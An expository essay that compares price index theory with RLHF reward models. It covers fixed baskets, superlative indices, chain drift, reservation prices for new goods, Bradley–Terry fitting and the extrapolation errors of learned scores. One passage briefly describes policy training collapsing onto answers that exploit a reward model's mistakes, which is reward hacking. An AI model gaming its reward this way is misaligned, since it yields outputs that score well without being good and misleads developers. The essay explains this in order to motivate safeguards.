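# What Index Number Theory Teaches About Aggregating Human Preferences into Scalar Rewards

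## Price indices and reward models: the problem they share

A price index is a single number that summarizes how a list of prices differs between two situations, usually two dates. The best-known example is the consumer price index, which governments use to report inflation and adjust pensions. A reward model is a machine-learning model that gives each output of an AI system a single score. Developers fit it to human judgments about which of two outputs is better, then train the AI system to produce outputs that score highly. Both reduce many facts to one number, and both have trouble with things missing from the data, such as a product that has just reached the shops or an answer unlike any that people have judged.

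Economists have worked on the price index version of this problem for about three centuries, whereas reward models in their present form are less than ten years old. In 1707 William Fleetwood considered the case of an Oxford student who stood to lose a fellowship under a fifteenth-century rule capping income at five pounds, and he gathered old prices to work out what five pounds had once bought.

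Reducing many numbers to one is called scalarization. Reddy and Plener (2006), in *The Choice of Index Number*, treat index number theory as the search for justified ways to scalarize. They point out that an economist's utility function also scalarizes, since it maps every bundle of goods to a single number. Likewise, according to *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024), the designers of many AI systems follow rational choice theory by representing a person's preferences as a scalar utility and deriving it more or less directly from the person's choices.

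The economists Franklin Fisher and Karl Shell, whom Reddy and Plener quote, asked of representing a vector by a scalar: "Isn't this always a losing assignment?" They answered that there is no finest level of detail to use instead (apples can be divided endlessly by type, size and quality), that very detailed data tend to be worse, and that the most useful model may be fairly coarse. In reward modelling, a training algorithm also needs to rank any two outputs and to average over all the outputs a model might produce, and a single score allows both.

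Little research connects price indices with reward models, and none seems to develop the comparison fully. *The Price of Intelligence* (2026) comes close by building a quality-adjusted price index for AI services, but it covers what AI costs to buy, not how developers train it. The parallels drawn here are inferences from two separate literatures, and some are looser than others.

### The index number problem

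Diewert and Shimizu (2025), in *Challenges in Consumer Price Index Construction*, state the problem in its barest form. Consumers buy N goods in some period, in quantities q₁ to q_N at prices p₁ to p_N. Their total spending is

e = p₁q₁ + p₂q₂ + … + p_N q_N

and the task is to find one number P for the level of prices and one number Q for the level of quantities such that

e = P × Q.

P can depend only on the prices and Q only on the quantities, and the formula for each must stay the same from period to period. These conditions are trivial to meet with one good, but Wolfgang Eichhorn proved in 1978 that they are impossible to meet with two or more.

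If such recipes existed, the ratio of two baskets' costs would equal the ratio of their Qs, whatever the prices. For example, one basket might hold two loaves and one bus ride, and another one loaf and two rides. When a loaf and a ride each cost $1, both baskets cost $3. When a loaf costs $2 and a ride still costs $1, the first basket costs $5 and the second $4. The quantities are the same in both cases, so no fixed pair of Qs can match the cost ratio at both sets of prices.

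Economists respond by giving up on levels and asking only for ratios. A price index compares the prices of period 1 with those of period 0, and it may draw on the prices and quantities of both periods. A companion quantity index (real GDP is one) does the same for quantities. Together they must account for the change in spending:

price index × quantity index = e₁ / e₀.

Under this condition, called the product test, choosing a price index also determines the quantity index.

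### A fixed basket

In 1823, Joseph Lowe set out in detail one of the earliest answers, which is still the easiest to explain. He proposed drawing up a representative list of what people consume in a year and pricing the same list at both dates. Suppose a household's weekly basket holds three goods.

| Good | Amount | Old price | New price | Old cost | New cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bread | 10 loaves | $2 | $3 | $20 | $30 |
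| Bus rides | 10 | $3 | $3 | $30 | $30 |
| Cinema tickets | 5 | $10 | $9 | $50 | $45 |
| Total | | | | $100 | $105 |

The index is 105/100, or 1.05, so prices have risen 5 percent. A plain average of the three price ratios (1.5, 1.0 and 0.9) would have given a rise of 13 percent, because it counts bread as heavily as cinema tickets. The basket weights each ratio by the good's share of spending, which gives 0.2 × 1.5 + 0.3 × 1.0 + 0.5 × 0.9 = 1.05. The weights matter because prices do not move in step. The National Research Council's *At What Price?* (2002) observes that if they did, any one price would do and nobody would need an index. If the household now spends $126 a week, a rise of 26 percent, the product test requires the price and quantity indices to multiply to 1.26, so the quantity index is 1.20.

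A price index that uses the earlier period's basket is a Laspeyres index, and one that uses the later period's basket is a Paasche index. Neither is quite a cost-of-living index, which compares what it costs to stay equally well off. In practice, agencies tend to use old baskets because they can collect prices much faster than quantities. For example, the American consumer price index for October 1999 used a basket from surveys of 1993 to 1995.

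An old basket doesn't include a product that nobody sold at the time of the survey. That product has no old price, so it has no price ratio to weight. The statistician can leave it out or try to estimate its reservation price, the lowest price at which nobody would have bought any.

### From human choices to a score

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a model to produce outputs that a reward model scores highly. It starts from a language model already trained to predict text and, usually, to imitate example answers.

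The first step is to collect comparisons. The model writes two answers to the same prompt, and a person, the annotator, picks the better one. Zeng, Viano and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback*, give the example of a student asking how to reply to a professor about a late assignment. One answer drafts a polite apology with a new deadline, and the other advises the student just to say they were busy. The annotator prefers the apology. According to Lambert, in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, much of the method's appeal is that people find choosing far easier than writing a good answer themselves. A developer may spend hundreds of thousands or millions of dollars on these comparisons, mostly through firms that supply professional annotators. The preferred answer may still be poor or even wrong, because the annotator only compares it with one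 other.

Next the developer fits the reward model. The usual assumption is the Bradley–Terry model, which dates from 1952 and whose early use was ranking sports teams from their results. It holds that the chance of preferring answer A to answer B depends only on the difference between their scores, r(A) and r(B):

probability that A beats B = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B))).

Two responses with equal scores each have a 50 percent chance of being chosen. A gap of 1 gives the higher-scoring response a 73 percent chance, a gap of 2 gives it 88 percent, and a gap of 3 gives it 95 percent. Fitting means adjusting the scores to make the annotators' actual choices as probable as possible.

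Economists know the S-shaped curve as the logit model of discrete choice, and Zeng and colleagues mention its early use for choices among urban transport modes. The formula above follows exactly if each answer has a true value, each annotator perceives that value with some random error, and the errors follow a bell-like distribution called the Gumbel. These assumptions are strong. *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (Sun, Shen and Ton, 2024) explains that they require every answer to have one true value and annotators to differ only by random deviations from it.

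Sun and colleagues also point out that reward modelling provides few comparisons per answer. When researchers rank whole chatbots by the same formula, they compare each one many times. One such ranking covered 130 models with 1.7 million comparisons, over 26,000 for each model. In reward modelling, each answer typically appears in only one comparison, so N answers yield only N/2 comparisons, too few to estimate a separate score for every answer. Developers instead train a neural network to compute scores from features of the text, so every score is a prediction from those features, even for answers that annotators compared.

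The last step trains the language model itself. Researchers call it the policy at this stage, meaning a rule that gives each possible output a probability. Training raises

average score − β × distance from the starting model,

where the distance (the Kullback–Leibler divergence) grows as the policy's probabilities drift from those of the model it started as, and β sets the price of drifting. Zhao (2026), in *From Approximation to Emergence*, proves what the ideal solution looks like: multiply each output's original probability by e^(r/β), then rescale so that the probabilities sum to one. With β at 1, an answer that scores 2 points above another becomes about 7 times likelier relative to it than before. With β at 0.5, it becomes about 55 times likelier.

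Direct preference optimization, a popular shortcut, combines the last two steps by training the policy directly on the comparisons, but it is based on the same formula. Human comparisons matter most where a program can't check the answer. In mathematics a program often can, so developers can build the pairs automatically.

### Only differences count

Adding 5 to the score of every answer to a given prompt leaves the differences between those scores unchanged. The predicted choices therefore stay the same, and no one could detect the change from any amount of comparison data. Because the zero of the scale is arbitrary, no one can tell from comparisons whether the answers to a prompt were all excellent or all poor.

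Zeng and colleagues note that the scores become unique once the value of one reference option is fixed. Price statisticians do the same when they set the base year to 100. If u stands for e^r, the Bradley–Terry formula becomes u(A) / (u(A) + u(B)), which depends only on the ratio of the two u's. Both fields therefore end up with ratios, but for different reasons. Eichhorn's theorem rules out price levels even with perfect data, whereas a reward model lacks a zero because the annotators only compared options with each other.

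The arbitrary constant can also differ from one prompt to the next, as Zhao's proof makes explicit. If two countries each set their price index to 100 in 2020, the indices don't show which country is more expensive. Similarly, a score of 4 on a medical question and a score of 2 on a request for a poem don't show that the medical answer is better. In the ideal version of policy training this does no harm, because the constant cancels when the probabilities are rescaled. It becomes a problem if someone reads the raw score as a grade, say to decide whether any of the available answers is good enough to send. Comparisons across prompts could in principle give the scores a common zero point, and Sun and colleagues see no inherent advantage in the usual practice of comparing only answers to the same prompt.

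The gap between two scores measures how reliably people choose one answer over the other, which can differ from how much the choice matters. The unit of the scale is therefore not a unit of welfare either. Suppose two essays are identical except that one has a glaring typo, and 99 of 100 annotators choose the clean one. The formula gives a gap of 4.6. Now suppose one of two answers about a drug interaction is much safer, but the danger is hard to spot and only 60 of 100 annotators choose the safer answer. The gap is then 0.4.

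The score differences must also add up. If A beats B 73 percent of the time and B beats C 73 percent of the time, each difference is 1, so A must score 2 above C and beat it 88 percent of the time. If annotators choose A over C only 60 percent of the time, no set of scores fits all three rates. *Attention-Limited Reward Learning* (2026) shows that, in general, an exact score exists only if the differences sum to zero around every closed loop of comparisons. Otherwise, the fitted scores are a compromise, which can even reverse the order that people would reach on careful reflection. Price indices have a closely related problem called chain drift. Multiplying a run of month-to-month indices can give a different answer from comparing the first month with the last, so prices that have returned to their starting point can appear to have risen or fallen.

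### Where the two line up, and where they part

| Price index | Reward model | Where the likeness is loose |
|---|---|---|
| Basket of goods | Comparison data | A basket records amounts, a comparison only a winner |
| Spending weights | Fitted trade-offs between qualities of an answer | Anyone can read the weights; the trade-offs lie scattered through a network's parameters |
| Base period | Model that produced the compared outputs | Households shop for their own ends; developers generate outputs in order to have them judged |
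| New good | Novel outcome | A new good has no old price; a novel outcome gets a score at once |
| Many households | Many annotators | A national basket totals a whole country's purchases; annotators are mostly hired workers |

The parallel in the base-period row is closer than it may look. Lowe wanted the basket revised every five years, and Lambert describes developers gathering new comparisons on outputs from the current family of models, since models differ in how they write. Meta collected preference data for Llama 2 in 14 rounds. In both fields, people renew the data because the old data no longer describes current behaviour.

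The new-good row does not show the most awkward difference between price indices and reward models. A missing price leaves an empty cell, and the statistician has to decide what to do about it. But a reward model returns a number for any text, and that number does not indicate whether the text lies within the model's coverage, the range of outputs for which the comparisons contain evidence.

Prices also come from people spending their own money under a budget. The household in the example could have had five more loaves for each cinema ticket but bought the tickets anyway, which shows something about how much it values them. An annotator who prefers a long, careful answer gives up nothing to get it. Some early RLHF projects asked annotators how strongly they preferred one answer, on an eight-point scale, but according to Lambert they reduced the ratings to a win or loss before training the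 reward model. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) lists other influences on these judgments, including the instructions, time pressure and ambiguity, and warns that a labeler may reward a wrong answer for sounding confident. A good Bradley–Terry fit does not rule out such biases, because a habitual liking for familiar formats or concise answers can fit the formula perfectly, as *Attention-Limited Reward Learning* points out.

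Purchases are not better evidence in every respect. The National Research Council reviews criticism, much of it from psychology, of economists' assumptions about how people behave and what makes them well off. Annotators can also judge qualities that aren't sold, such as honesty or tact. Still, a spending weight reflects what people gave up to buy something, which a trade-off fitted to annotators' opinions does not.

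The larger difference is in how the number is used. A statistical agency publishes its index, and others use it to adjust pensions or tax brackets. If the index is half a point too high, pensions rise half a point too much. In RLHF, the training process searches for outputs with high scores, and it rewards an output equally whether the output is good or the reward model overrates it. Zhao warns that without the penalty on distance, training can collapse onto a narrow set of answers that exploit the reward model's mistakes, which is why β is included. Index construction has no counterpart to β, since households do not choose their groceries to raise the consumer price index.

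## When an index is exact, and how much depends on its weights

People buy less of what has become expensive, so the cost of a fixed basket differs from the cost of living. The gap depends on how much relative prices have moved and how readily people switch. A simple formula is exact for some patterns of switching, but for others, output can appear to have doubled or grown fifteenfold depending on the choice of weights.

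### Four indices and one household

Suppose a household buys only tea and coffee. Its utility (the economist's number for how well off it is) is √(xy) when it buys x packets of tea and y packets of coffee a month. At first, a packet of either costs $1, and the household spends $20. Its best choice is 10 packets of each, for a utility of 10. Then coffee rises to $4 while tea stays at $1. The cheapest way to get back to a utility of 10 is now to buy 20 packets of tea and 5 of coffee, which costs $40. Suppose the household's income rises just enough to afford this combination, and it buys it.

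Let p⁰ and p¹ stand for the old and new prices, q⁰ and q¹ for the old and new baskets, and p·q for the cost of basket q at prices p. The two fixed-basket indices are

Laspeyres = p¹·q⁰ / p⁰·q⁰ = 50/20 = 2.5

Paasche = p¹·q¹ / p⁰·q¹ = 40/25 = 1.6.

The American economist Irving Fisher championed their geometric mean:

Fisher = √(Laspeyres × Paasche) = √(2.5 × 1.6) = 2.

The cost-of-living index goes back to the Russian economist Alexander Konüs, who defined it in 1924. If C(u, p) is the least spending that gives utility u at prices p, then

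Konüs = C(u, p¹) / C(u, p⁰) = 40/20 = 2.

The Laspeyres index is too high because it uses the cost of the old basket at the new prices, $50, when a cheaper basket would restore the household's old standard of living. The Paasche index is too low because it divides by the cost of the new basket at the old prices. That cost is $25, but $20 would have bought the same utility at those prices.

Diewert (2021), in *The Economic Approach to Index Number Theory*, shows that both arguments assume only that the household spends no more than it must. But the Laspeyres index is an upper limit for the cost of keeping the old standard of living, while the Paasche index is a lower limit for the cost of keeping the new one. In the example, both standards are a utility of 10, so the true index lies between Laspeyres and Paasche. When the standards differ, Konüs proved only that the true index for some standard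 between them lies between Laspeyres and Paasche.

The gap widens as prices move apart. The same household would give these results for other new prices of coffee:

| New coffee price | Paasche | True index | Laspeyres | Laspeyres too high by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $1.10 | 1.048 | 1.049 | 1.050 | 0.1% |
| $2 | 1.33 | 1.41 | 1.50 | 6% |
| $4 | 1.60 | 2.00 | 2.50 | 25% |
| $16 | 1.88 | 4.00 | 8.50 | 113% |

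For small changes, the error grows with the square of the price change. A 10 percent rise gives a Laspeyres error of 0.11 percent, and two such rises in a row give 0.45 percent, about four times as much. For large changes, the fixed-basket indexes end up far from the true index. The Paasche index in this example never reaches 2, however expensive coffee becomes, because the household ends up buying almost only tea.

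### Formulas that are right for somebody

The Fisher index matches the truth in every row of that table, and this is no accident. Economists call an index formula exact for a family of preferences if it equals the true index for every household with those preferences that spends its money as well as it can. The Fisher index is exact for households whose utility has the form

f(q) = √(sum of a_ik q_i q_k over all pairs of goods i and k), with a_ik = a_ki.

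Setting the tea–coffee coefficient to ½ in both orders, and the others to zero, gives √(xy).

The proof, which Diewert gives in full, rests on one cancellation. When a household with this kind of utility has chosen its best basket, each price divided by total spending e equals the sum over k of a_ik q_k, divided by f². So the cost of the new basket at the old prices, as a share of old spending, is

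p⁰·q¹ / e⁰ = S / f(q⁰)²,

where S is the sum of a_ik q⁰_i q¹_k over all pairs. The cost of the old basket at the new prices, as a share of new spending, is

p¹·q⁰ / e¹ = S / f(q¹)²,

with the same S, because a_ik = a_ki. Dividing one by the other removes S and leaves the square of f(q¹)/f(q⁰), the change in utility. In the example the two shares are 25/20 and 50/40. Both are 1.25, so their ratio is 1 and the household is exactly as well off as before. With 100 goods the utility function has 5,050 separate coefficients, and nobody has to estimate any of them.

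Real households need not have preferences of this form. But the family is flexible, meaning that for any smooth homothetic utility function, some member has the same level, slopes and curvature at a chosen point. In 1976 Diewert called an index superlative if it is exact for a flexible family. There are infinitely many superlative indices, including the Walsh and the Törnqvist. The Walsh index is the cost of a basket at new prices divided by its cost at old prices, where the basket holds the geometric mean of the old and new amounts of each good. The Törnqvist index is a geometric average of the price ratios, weighted by each good's average share of spending in the two periods. For the household above, both equal exactly 2.

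They part company when the assumption fails and prices have moved far. Suppose a second household switches more readily, with an elasticity of substitution of 3 where the first household's is 1. (Its utility is x and y each raised to the power ⅔, added, and the sum raised to the power 3/2.)

| New coffee price | True index | Walsh | Törnqvist | Fisher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $1.10 | 1.046 | 1.046 | 1.046 | 1.046 |
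| $2 | 1.26 | 1.26 | 1.27 | 1.29 |
| $4 | 1.37 | 1.33 | 1.47 | 1.62 |

The Fisher index is off by about a thousandth of one percent at $1.10, but it is 18 percent too high at $4. A local approximation becomes less accurate as the changes get larger, and Diewert recommends superlative indices only when the two baskets are fairly close. The formulas approximate one another when prices and quantities have changed little, so disagreement among them is a useful warning that the changes are large.

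### What a finite set of choices can settle

A statistician can observe the household's purchases but not its utility function. If the household bought basket A when it could have afforded basket B, economists say it revealed a preference for A over B, and a strict preference if B would have cost less. A set of purchases is consistent if no chain of these preferences leads from A to B while another purchase reveals a strict preference for B over A. Afriat proved in 1967 that the purchases are consistent exactly when some continuous, concave and increasing utility function explains all of them.

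The test applies to any chooser. In *The Emergence of Economic Rationality of GPT*, Chen, Liu and colleagues (2023) gave GPT-3.5-Turbo, an early chatbot model, sets of 25 choices in which it divided 100 points between two goods. Its choices were more consistent than those of 347 Americans in a parallel experiment. But the model's choices became much less consistent when the experimenters stated the same prices as points per unit instead of units per point.

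Data that pass the test can still be consistent with a wide range of values for the true index. In the tea and coffee example, suppose a statistician knows only the first purchase, 10 packets of each at $1 a packet. At the new prices, $50 would be enough to keep the household as well off, because it would buy the old basket. Less than $20 would not be enough, because any basket that costs less than $20 at the new prices also cost less than $20 at the old ones, when the household could have bought it but chose another. The true index therefore lies between 1 and 2.5. It would be 1 for a household that doesn't care which of the two it drinks, and 2.5 for one that always wants them in equal amounts.

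The second purchase, 20 packets of tea and 5 of coffee for $40, does not narrow this range. Neither basket was affordable when the household bought the other, so the purchases don't show which it prefers. To raise the lower limit, the statistician has to assume that preferences are homothetic, meaning that the household would keep buying tea and coffee in the same proportions if its income changed but prices did not. Then 16 packets of tea and 4 of coffee would be its best use of $32 at the new prices. That basket would also have cost $20 at the old prices, when the household chose 10 packets of each instead. So the household now needs at least $32 to be as well off as before, and the index is at least 32/20, or 1.6, which is the Paasche index.

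Afriat (1972), in *The Theory of International Comparisons of Real Income and Prices*, proves the general result that two purchases and homothetic preferences confine the index to the interval between Paasche and Laspeyres, and that every point in the interval is compatible with some such preferences. Afriat writes that "no principle is explicitly available here for discriminating between admissible points." The Fisher index is always one of these points, because the quadratic family can explain any two purchases that homothetic preferences can explain. With three or more purchases, that is no longer guaranteed.

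More observations can tighten the limits. Wu (2025), in *International Comparisons*, pooled price and consumption data from many countries and looked for a single utility function that would explain them. The resulting limits on the relative cost of living between two countries were on average 23 percent better than those from the two countries' data alone. One set of non-homothetic preferences could account for nearly all of the sample's output in 2017. Superlative indices fell within the limits more often than other formulas did, and the breaches were usually modest. So the formulas in official use do reasonably well on the price differences among today's countries.

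### Fifteenfold or double

Everything so far carries over to quantities, with prices as the weights. A Laspeyres quantity index values both baskets at the old prices, and a Paasche quantity index values both at the new ones. For the tea and coffee household,

Laspeyres quantity = p⁰·q¹ / p⁰·q⁰ = 25/20 = 1.25

Paasche quantity = p¹·q¹ / p¹·q⁰ = 40/50 = 0.8.

The household's consumption has grown by 25 percent when measured at the old prices but shrunk by 20 percent at the new ones. The household is exactly as well off as before, so the weights alone determine even the direction of the measured change. The Fisher quantity index is √(1.25 × 0.8), or 1, meaning no change. Diewert (2026), in *On the Theory and Practice of Proper Indexes*, makes a fairly strong case for this index when there are only two periods to compare.

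Such differences can be enormous in real data. In 1951 the economist Alexander Gerschenkron calculated how much American machinery output had grown between 1899 and 1939. With 1899 set to 100, output in 1939 was 1,542 at 1899 prices and 198 at 1939 prices, which is growth of 7.1 percent or 1.7 percent a year. The machines whose output grew most had become relatively cheap, so valuing them at their old, higher prices makes total growth look much larger.

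The Fisher index for these figures, the geometric mean of the Laspeyres and Paasche indices, is about 553. *A Critique of CIA Estimates of Soviet Performance from the Gerschenkron Perspective* (Dikhanov, 1999) quotes Gerschenkron's view that taking this mean would be meaningless. Gerschenkron wanted readers to accept the difference between the two sets of weights, which an average would only disguise. In the theory of exact indices, 553 is right for some preferences, but there is little reason to think that anyone has those preferences over so large a change.

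The effect also appears over periods shorter than forty years. Dikhanov reports that American manufacturing output grew by 4.7 percent a year from 1977 to 1987 at 1977 prices (58 percent over the decade), but by 1.6 percent a year at 1987 prices (17 percent over the decade). For the durable equipment that American businesses bought between 1959 and 1987, the rates were 26.1 and 4.7 percent a year. Compounded over 28 years, the first rate gives growth of about 660-fold and the second less than fourfold. Faced with such gaps, the agency responsible for the American national accounts stopped using fixed base years.

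The same thing happens between countries, where each economy looks larger at the other's prices. In a 1990 comparison with Austria, Soviet GDP at Soviet prices was only about 62 percent of its value at Austrian prices. Afriat's analysis shows that the true price index can fall outside the Laspeyres and Paasche indices when preferences are not homothetic. In the tea and coffee example, it can then be as low as 1, below the Paasche figure of 1.6. This contradicts Dikhanov, who also claims that the two indices bound every index with an economic interpretation, including those for preferences that are not homothetic.

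### Rich and poor, and the route between them

The household with utility √(xy) spends half its money on coffee whether it is rich or poor. With homothetic preferences like these, the least cost of reaching a utility u is u multiplied by a price level c(p) that depends only on prices. Here c(p) is twice the square root of the product of the tea and coffee prices. Since u cancels out of the Konüs ratio, the index is c(p¹)/c(p⁰) for everyone with these preferences, whatever their standard of living.

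This split of spending into a price level and a quantity level works only for baskets that the household would choose at the prices it faces. At the new prices, c(p) is 4 and the household's chosen basket has a utility of 10, so their product is $40, which is what the basket costs. The old basket has the same utility but costs $50. The split is therefore consistent with Eichhorn's theorem, which proves that no such split can hold for every combination of prices and quantities, including baskets that no sensible household would buy.

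Diewert and Shimizu trace the conditions to a 1974 paper by Paul Samuelson and Subramanian Swamy. For the price level not to depend on quantities, preferences must be homothetic. For one index to serve many households, the households must also share those preferences and face the same prices. Afriat objects that rich people and rich countries buy whole kinds of goods that poor ones go without, whereas under homothetic preferences both would buy the same goods in the same proportions. Angus Deaton and Alan Heston, in a passage Wu quotes, consider the assumption falsified by "more than 150 years of empirical demand analysis". Diewert accepts that it is false for consumption as a whole but thinks it is probably an acceptable approximation within narrow groups of goods.

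Without it, an index can depend on the path that prices and incomes take. Suppose a household spends half its income on bread when poor and a tenth when rich. The price of bread doubles while the household is poor. The household then becomes rich, the price of bread halves, and the household becomes poor again. All prices and the household's income are back where they began. An index that weights each price change by current spending shares rises by a factor of 2^0.5, or 1.41, then falls by a factor of 2^0.1, or 1.07, and ends 32 percent above its starting point. If the price had doubled while the household was rich and halved while it was poor, the index would have ended 24 percent below its starting point.

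An index that multiplies period-to-period comparisons in this way, with new weights for each, is a chained index. Chaining is attractive because neighbouring periods are usually alike, so the choice of formula matters little for any one link. If coffee goes from $1 to $4 in two steps, through $2, the √(xy) household's chained Laspeyres index is 1.5 × 1.5 = 2.25, and its chained Paasche index is about 1.78. With four equal percentage steps, they are 2.12 and 1.88. The direct comparison gave 2.5 and 1.6, and the true index is 2.

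Chaining helps when prices move steadily in one direction, but it can make an index less accurate when they rise and fall. If coffee goes from $1 to $4 and back to $1, the chained Laspeyres index is 2.5 × 0.625, or 1.56, although no price has changed overall. The chained Fisher index is 2 × 0.5, or 1, which is correct. But even the Fisher index drifts when people stock up. Suppose a household normally buys 10 packets each of tea and coffee a week, at $1 a packet. One week coffee is on sale for 50 cents and the household buys 40 packets. The next week the price returns to $1 and the household, which still has plenty, buys only 2. The week after that it buys 10 again. Its tea purchases stay the same throughout. The Fisher link is 0.67 going into the sale and 1.35 coming out, so the chained index is about 0.90 after one sale. After twelve such sales it would be about 0.30, although every price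 would be back where it started.

The formula fails here because its theory assumes that people consume goods in the same period they buy them. Diewert and Shimizu treat chain drift as one of the two main problems of building price indices from shops' scanner data. They survey a remedy that compares many periods at once. This largely removes the drift, but the statistician must then decide how to link each new month's results to figures already published.

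### Reasonable tests that conflict

Other economists set preferences aside and judge formulas by whether they have the properties that a price index ought to have, known as tests or axioms. If no price has changed, the index should be 1. It should not depend on whether the statistician measures milk in pints or litres. It should lie between the smallest and the largest individual price change. And if the index from one year to the next is 2, the index calculated backwards should be one half. The Laspeyres and Paasche indices fail this last requirement, the time reversal test. The Dutch economist Nicolaas Pierson, who proposed it in 1896, was so dismayed by how many formulas failed that he recommended giving up index numbers altogether.

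Diewert and Shimizu list 21 such tests, and only the Fisher index passes all of them. But it fails a 22nd, the circularity test, which requires that chaining two links give the same answer as a direct comparison. Circularity would rule out chain drift, but it conflicts with other tests that seem just as reasonable.

If a price index is always positive and circular, the change from period 1 to period 2 must equal g(p², q²)/g(p¹, q¹), where the same function g is applied to each period's prices and quantities. When only quantities change, the index must equal 1, so g cannot depend on quantities. The index is therefore a ratio of price levels that depend only on prices. Konüs and S. S. Byushgens showed in 1926 that if the choice of units must not affect the index either, it can only be a product of the price ratios, each raised to a constant power.

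An index with constant powers has weights that stay the same whatever people buy. Constant weights of one half are correct for the household with utility √(xy). But the household that switches more readily cuts coffee's share of its spending from a half to a seventeenth when coffee's price reaches $4. Constant weights of one half still give this household an index of 2, when its true index is 1.37. A fixed-basket index is circular without constant powers, and it does not depend on units so long as the statistician converts the amounts in the basket along with the prices. But its basket also stays the same whatever people buy. Fisher concluded that an index should not have to be circular, because comparing different pairs of years properly requires different weights.

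Reddy and Plener prove a broader result of this kind for comparisons among three or more countries or dates. They ask for four properties. Each set of index numbers should have some welfare interpretation. Direct and indirect comparisons should agree. Only prices and quantities should matter, not which country they belong to. The comparison between two countries should depend on those two alone, so that the cost of living in Zambia relative to the United States does not change when Japanese consumption does. Their exogeneity theorem shows that an index system has all four properties if and only if every number it produces is based on the same fixed standard of welfare.

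Such a standard cannot come from the data, because it has to stay the same whatever the data are. The statistician must choose it, and Reddy and Plener regard this choice as a value judgement that no formula can avoid. A statistician who prefers weights that follow people's purchases must either give up one of the four properties or accept a standard that changes between data sets. If the standard changes, comparing results across data sets requires a further judgement about how the standards relate.

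### The same arithmetic in a reward model

A reward model also weights different qualities, and it learns those weights from a limited range of examples. Suppose people value an answer at √(xy), where x is its thoroughness and y its clarity, and all the answers they compared score close to 10 on both. Near that point an extra unit of either is worth the same, so (x + y)/2 fits their choices very well. This is the Laspeyres method, which takes its weights from the old situation.

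| Thoroughness, clarity | Fitted score | True value |
|---|---|---|
| 10, 10 | 10 | 10 |
| 11, 9 | 10 | 9.95 |
| 20, 5 | 12.5 | 10 |
| 30, 1 | 15.5 | 5.5 |

The fitted score is 25 percent too high for the answer with 20 and 5. The household's apparent gain at the old prices was also 25 percent, for the same reason. When each quality has diminishing returns, a straight-line extrapolation like this one always gives too high a score.

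Reward models are neural networks and can fit both curves and straight lines, much as superlative indices allow for curvature, but they can learn the curve only if the comparisons contain enough evidence of it. In the Bradley–Terry model, a true difference of 0.05 between the first two answers in the table means that people choose the balanced one 51.25 percent of the time. Distinguishing that from an even split would take about 6,000 comparisons of this one pair, and developers usually collect only one comparison per pair. The curvature is hard to detect and hardly matters near the options that people compared, but it decides the ranking far from them. The fitted scores predict that people would choose the answer with 20 and 5 over the balanced one 92 percent of the time, when in truth they would be indifferent.

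Afriat's limits apply only partly to annotators' comparisons. A household's purchase is evidence about every basket it could have afforded, while an annotator's choice is evidence about only one rejected alternative. Comparisons therefore restrict the value of a distant outcome even less than purchases would, unless the developer assumes something about the shape of people's preferences. A neural network always builds in some such assumption, but it is much harder to state than "homothetic" or "quadratic".

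The Fisher, Walsh and Törnqvist indices improve on the Laspeyres index by basing their weights on the quantities people bought at the new prices as well as at the old. The equivalent for a reward model is to collect comparisons among the new outputs. Until developers do this, the model scores those outputs with the old weights alone. Developers who collect comparisons in rounds are in effect chaining, which keeps each step short but may let small errors accumulate across rounds.

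## What a new good is worth

A fixed basket leaves out new goods, however much they benefit people. Suppose a household can buy only tea, at $1 a packet, and buys 20 packets a month. Then coffee arrives, also at $1, and the household switches to 10 packets of each. It could have kept buying 20 packets of tea, so it presumably prefers the new basket. Yet the Laspeyres index is 1, because the old basket still costs $20. A statistician can't calculate the Paasche index, because it requires an old price for coffee and coffee had none.

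Diewert and Shimizu name this lack of matching prices and chain drift as the two main problems with scanner data. Matching prices are often missing because products come and go. *Quality Adjustment at Scale* (Ehrlich, Haltiwanger and colleagues, 2025) found quarterly entry and exit rates of 4.5 to 13.5 percent in American sales of memory cards, coffee makers, headphones, boys' jeans and work shoes. Some of the new items differed from old ones only in their packaging.

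Agencies have usually added a new good to the basket only after it has been on sale for some time, and followed its price from that date. This misses whatever people gained when the good arrived, and any fall in its price before the agency added it. The American consumer price index left out mobile phones for about 15 years. *Measuring the Welfare Gain from Personal Computers* (Greenwood and Kopecky, 2007) cites the economist Jerry Hausman's estimate that the delay biased the price index for telecommunications services by up to 2 percent a year.

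### The price at which nobody would buy

In 1940 the British economist John Hicks proposed filling the gap with the reservation price. At that price people would have bought no coffee, so the statistician can enter it as the old price, with an old quantity of zero, and apply the usual formulas. The arrival of a new good then counts as a fall in its price, from the reservation price to the actual one. Erwin Rothbarth treated such "virtual prices" mathematically in 1941, in work on wartime rationing, and others later applied the idea to goods that disappear.

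Suppose the household would have bought no coffee at $2 or more. At the old prices, the new basket would have cost 10 × $1 + 10 × $2 = $30, so the Paasche index is 20/30, or 0.67. The Laspeyres index is still 1, because the old basket contains no coffee and the reservation price is multiplied by zero. The Fisher index is √(1 × 0.67), or 0.82, so the cost of living has fallen by 18 percent. This figure is exact for a household with utility √(x² + 4xy + y²), where x is tea and y is coffee. Its reservation price for coffee is $2, and its $20 used to buy a utility of 20 and now buys 24.5.

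Other households could make the same purchases and gain far more. The household from the previous section with an elasticity of substitution of 3 would also buy 20 packets of tea before coffee arrived and 10 packets of each afterwards, and so would the household with utility √(xy).

| Household's utility | Reservation price of coffee | Rise in utility when coffee arrives |
|---|---|---|
| √(x² + 4xy + y²) | $2 | 22% |
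| (x^⅔ + y^⅔)^(3/2) | Infinite | 41% |
| √(xy) | Infinite | Infinite |

The last household has a utility of zero without coffee, so no amount of tea could make up for its absence. A small change in the price of coffee would distinguish this household from the other two, because it substitutes less readily. The first two households have the same elasticity of substitution, 3, at the basket they buy, so they would respond almost identically to a small price change, even though one gains nearly twice as much from the new good as the other.

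Nobody buys a good at its reservation price, so the statistician cannot observe that price and has to infer it by extending the demand curve from prices at which people do buy.

### Two ways to extend a demand curve

*Estimating the Benefits of New Products* (Diewert and Feenstra, 2022) compares the two simplest extensions. Suppose the new good sells at price p₁, people buy q₁ of it, and spending on it is a share s of total spending E. Let σ be the elasticity of demand, so that a 1 percent price rise cuts purchases by about σ percent. The buyers' gain is the consumer surplus, the most they would have paid for what they bought minus what they did pay. On a graph, it is the area below the demand curve and above p₁.

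The first extension assumes that the elasticity is the same at every price, so that demand is q = k p^(−σ) for some constant k. Purchases shrink as the price rises but never reach zero, so the reservation price is infinite. The surplus is still finite if σ is above 1, because purchases then shrink fast enough:

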